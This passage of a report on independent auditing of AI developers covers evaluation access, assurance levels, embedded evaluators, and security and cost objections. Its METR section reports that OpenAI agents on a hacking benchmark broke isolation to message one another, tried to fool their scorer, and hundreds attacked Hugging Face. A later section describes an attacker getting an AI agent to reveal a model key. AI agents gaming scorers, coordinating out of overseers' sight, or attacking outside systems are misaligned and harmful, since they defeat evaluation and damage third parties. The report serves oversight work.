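Lack of time can restrict an evaluation as much as lack of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In that time, evaluators can look for obvious problems but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. Low query limits can also prevent them from reaching statistically significant results. A disadvantage of longer evaluations is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

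Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how much confidence an audit justifies, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly comment on one system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible.

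This scale is useful for counterfactual queries because a precise flip rate can still come from an unreliable source, such as an audit interface that the auditor couldn't compare with the ordinary product.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors see a model's internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff, as far as the audit requires. The company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or have an AI system summarise it. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. If a lender replaced its model, for example, the old flip rate would no longer count.

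### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After an incident in July 2026, outside investigators got unusually deep access to a company's records but no access to the main model involved. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

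About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as what instructions the agents had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

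The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this sample, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for use of the agents' main message board. Together the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether anything important was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

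A regulator could use the same method before replaying logged decisions. If a lender supplies a log of its refusals, the regulator can take a random sample of refusal letters from another source and check that each one appears in the log.

Even complete transcripts couldn't show what the agents would have done under different conditions. One of the seven questions was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The most direct test would have been to run the agents again in a sealed environment, half with impossible tasks and half with similar but solvable ones, and compare how often each group cheated. But the investigators couldn't query the main model. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model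 as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so outsiders couldn't have tested it as customers.

OpenAI had good reason to shut down a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it could have kept a copy for controlled replays. Future agreements might require such copies. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that had also taken part in the message board, and they used it to analyse the transcripts. Replays with Sol might have provided some evidence about the effect of impossible tasks, but not about how the main model would have responded.

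OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR was free to describe the terms and broad scope of the investigation. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

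Redactions influenced the report, and so did METR's concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. METR acknowledged that this concern affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator whose next invitation depends on the company will always face some of this pressure, even if nobody at the company applies it.

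### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access comparable to an employee's. They could follow models through training, speak to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation.

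Access during training could help evaluators search for hidden objectives. An evaluator who notices odd behaviour in a finished model could run the same pair of queries on earlier versions to find out when the behaviour began, then examine the training data from that period. Outside testers usually have access only to the released version.

Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also pays for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to depend less on payments from the companies they audit. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry.

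In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. News reports emphasized different publishing terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic couldn't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) focused on the company's power to require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

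METR's first reports under the arrangement, published in November, showed that these terms together allowed it to publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's assessment of the risk that AI systems would automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

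METR stated in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see where they had to rely on its judgement.

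Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted.

Publishing terms can also depend on when a test takes place. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that outside evaluators could publish independent tests of OpenAI's released models without approval. If they tested a model before release, OpenAI could review and redact their report. It also had the final say over which of their findings appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

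A discrimination audit should be easier to publish than an assessment of AI research, because a flip rate and a description of the pairs reveal little about how a company trains its models. The company might still want to conceal the system prompt, which another auditor would need to repeat the test exactly. In that case, the auditor could give the full prompt to the regulator and publish a summary.

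All of this access is voluntary, so companies can decide whom to admit. Nine days before Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute. A regulator can't plan an audit that depends on a company's consent, even though a company that admits only some evaluators is more open than one that admits none.

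### Companies' objections

Companies object that auditors could copy a model, extract private data or leak secrets, and that audits take up staff time. How serious these risks are depends largely on what the auditor can see.

#### Copying the model

An auditor who submits ordinary queries to a public product learns nothing that a customer with as many accounts couldn't learn. Grey-box access carries a greater risk of exposing company secrets. A language model calculates scores for tens of thousands of possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who compares the full sets of scores for many prompts can work out the list's length, which companies often keep secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to a model's activations and gradients could reveal even more, possibly including some of its weights.

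An auditor often doesn't need scores for every word. To test a hiring model, the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" may be enough, and they reveal far less. If the auditor does need the model's internals, the company can give access through an interface or at a secure site while keeping the weights on its own servers.

#### Private data and leaks

Audits can expose personal information, because language models can reproduce passages from their training data, which may include such information, and a company's logs contain real people's files. Auditors can avoid some of this risk by testing with invented applicants, and a platform can add noise to results about real users. For material that auditors have to see, Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information each person needs, and records of what auditors open and do.

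Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Financial auditors can see sensitive records at competing firms because they are bound by confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and laws against conflicts of interest.

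Those safeguards don't stop outsiders from attacking the auditor. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year. In March, an attacker found a researcher's experimental web app that had accidentally become public and got an AI agent running on it to reveal a key to a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations use models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

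In May, METR learned that hackers, possibly looking for access to advanced models, were probing its systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive AI model output. It found no sign that the hackers had obtained any of this output.

The damage was limited, partly because the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could use. METR keeps more sensitive access separate. In February, METR (2026) had described a system with six levels of confidentiality, in which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model and refer to it by a codename. After the attacks, it hired a head of security, added alerts for unusual spending and separated its public services from its internal ones.

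These incidents support the companies' argument that attackers can get in through an auditor. They are a better argument for requiring auditors to meet security standards than for refusing them access, especially if the auditor only needs to query a product that is already public. A regulator that holds keys to unreleased models or a lender's customer files would need much stricter security.

Keeping a record of every query is a common safeguard, but the record can help the company prepare for the next audit. The European Commission can require logging to be switched off. Alternatively, an independent body could hold the record and open it only if someone suspects a leak or disputes a result.

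#### Cost

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lack staff with the time and experience to set up secure access. They suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, and that both sides use standard terms so that they don't have to negotiate every audit from scratch.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how demanding a complex case can be. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators at some length while the company was still running its own inquiry, and staff assembled new datasets between visits. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 400 million, because the transcripts were too long to analyse under the lower limit.

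A counterfactual audit for discrimination would usually be much smaller. If each application and its answer took 2,000 tokens, the audit of 1,175 pairs worked out earlier would use 4.7 million tokens. The investigators' original limit would have allowed that many in about seven seconds. Even at ten cents a query, the audit would cost $235. The company would spend far more on agreeing the terms, setting up access and checking any pairs it wanted to dispute.
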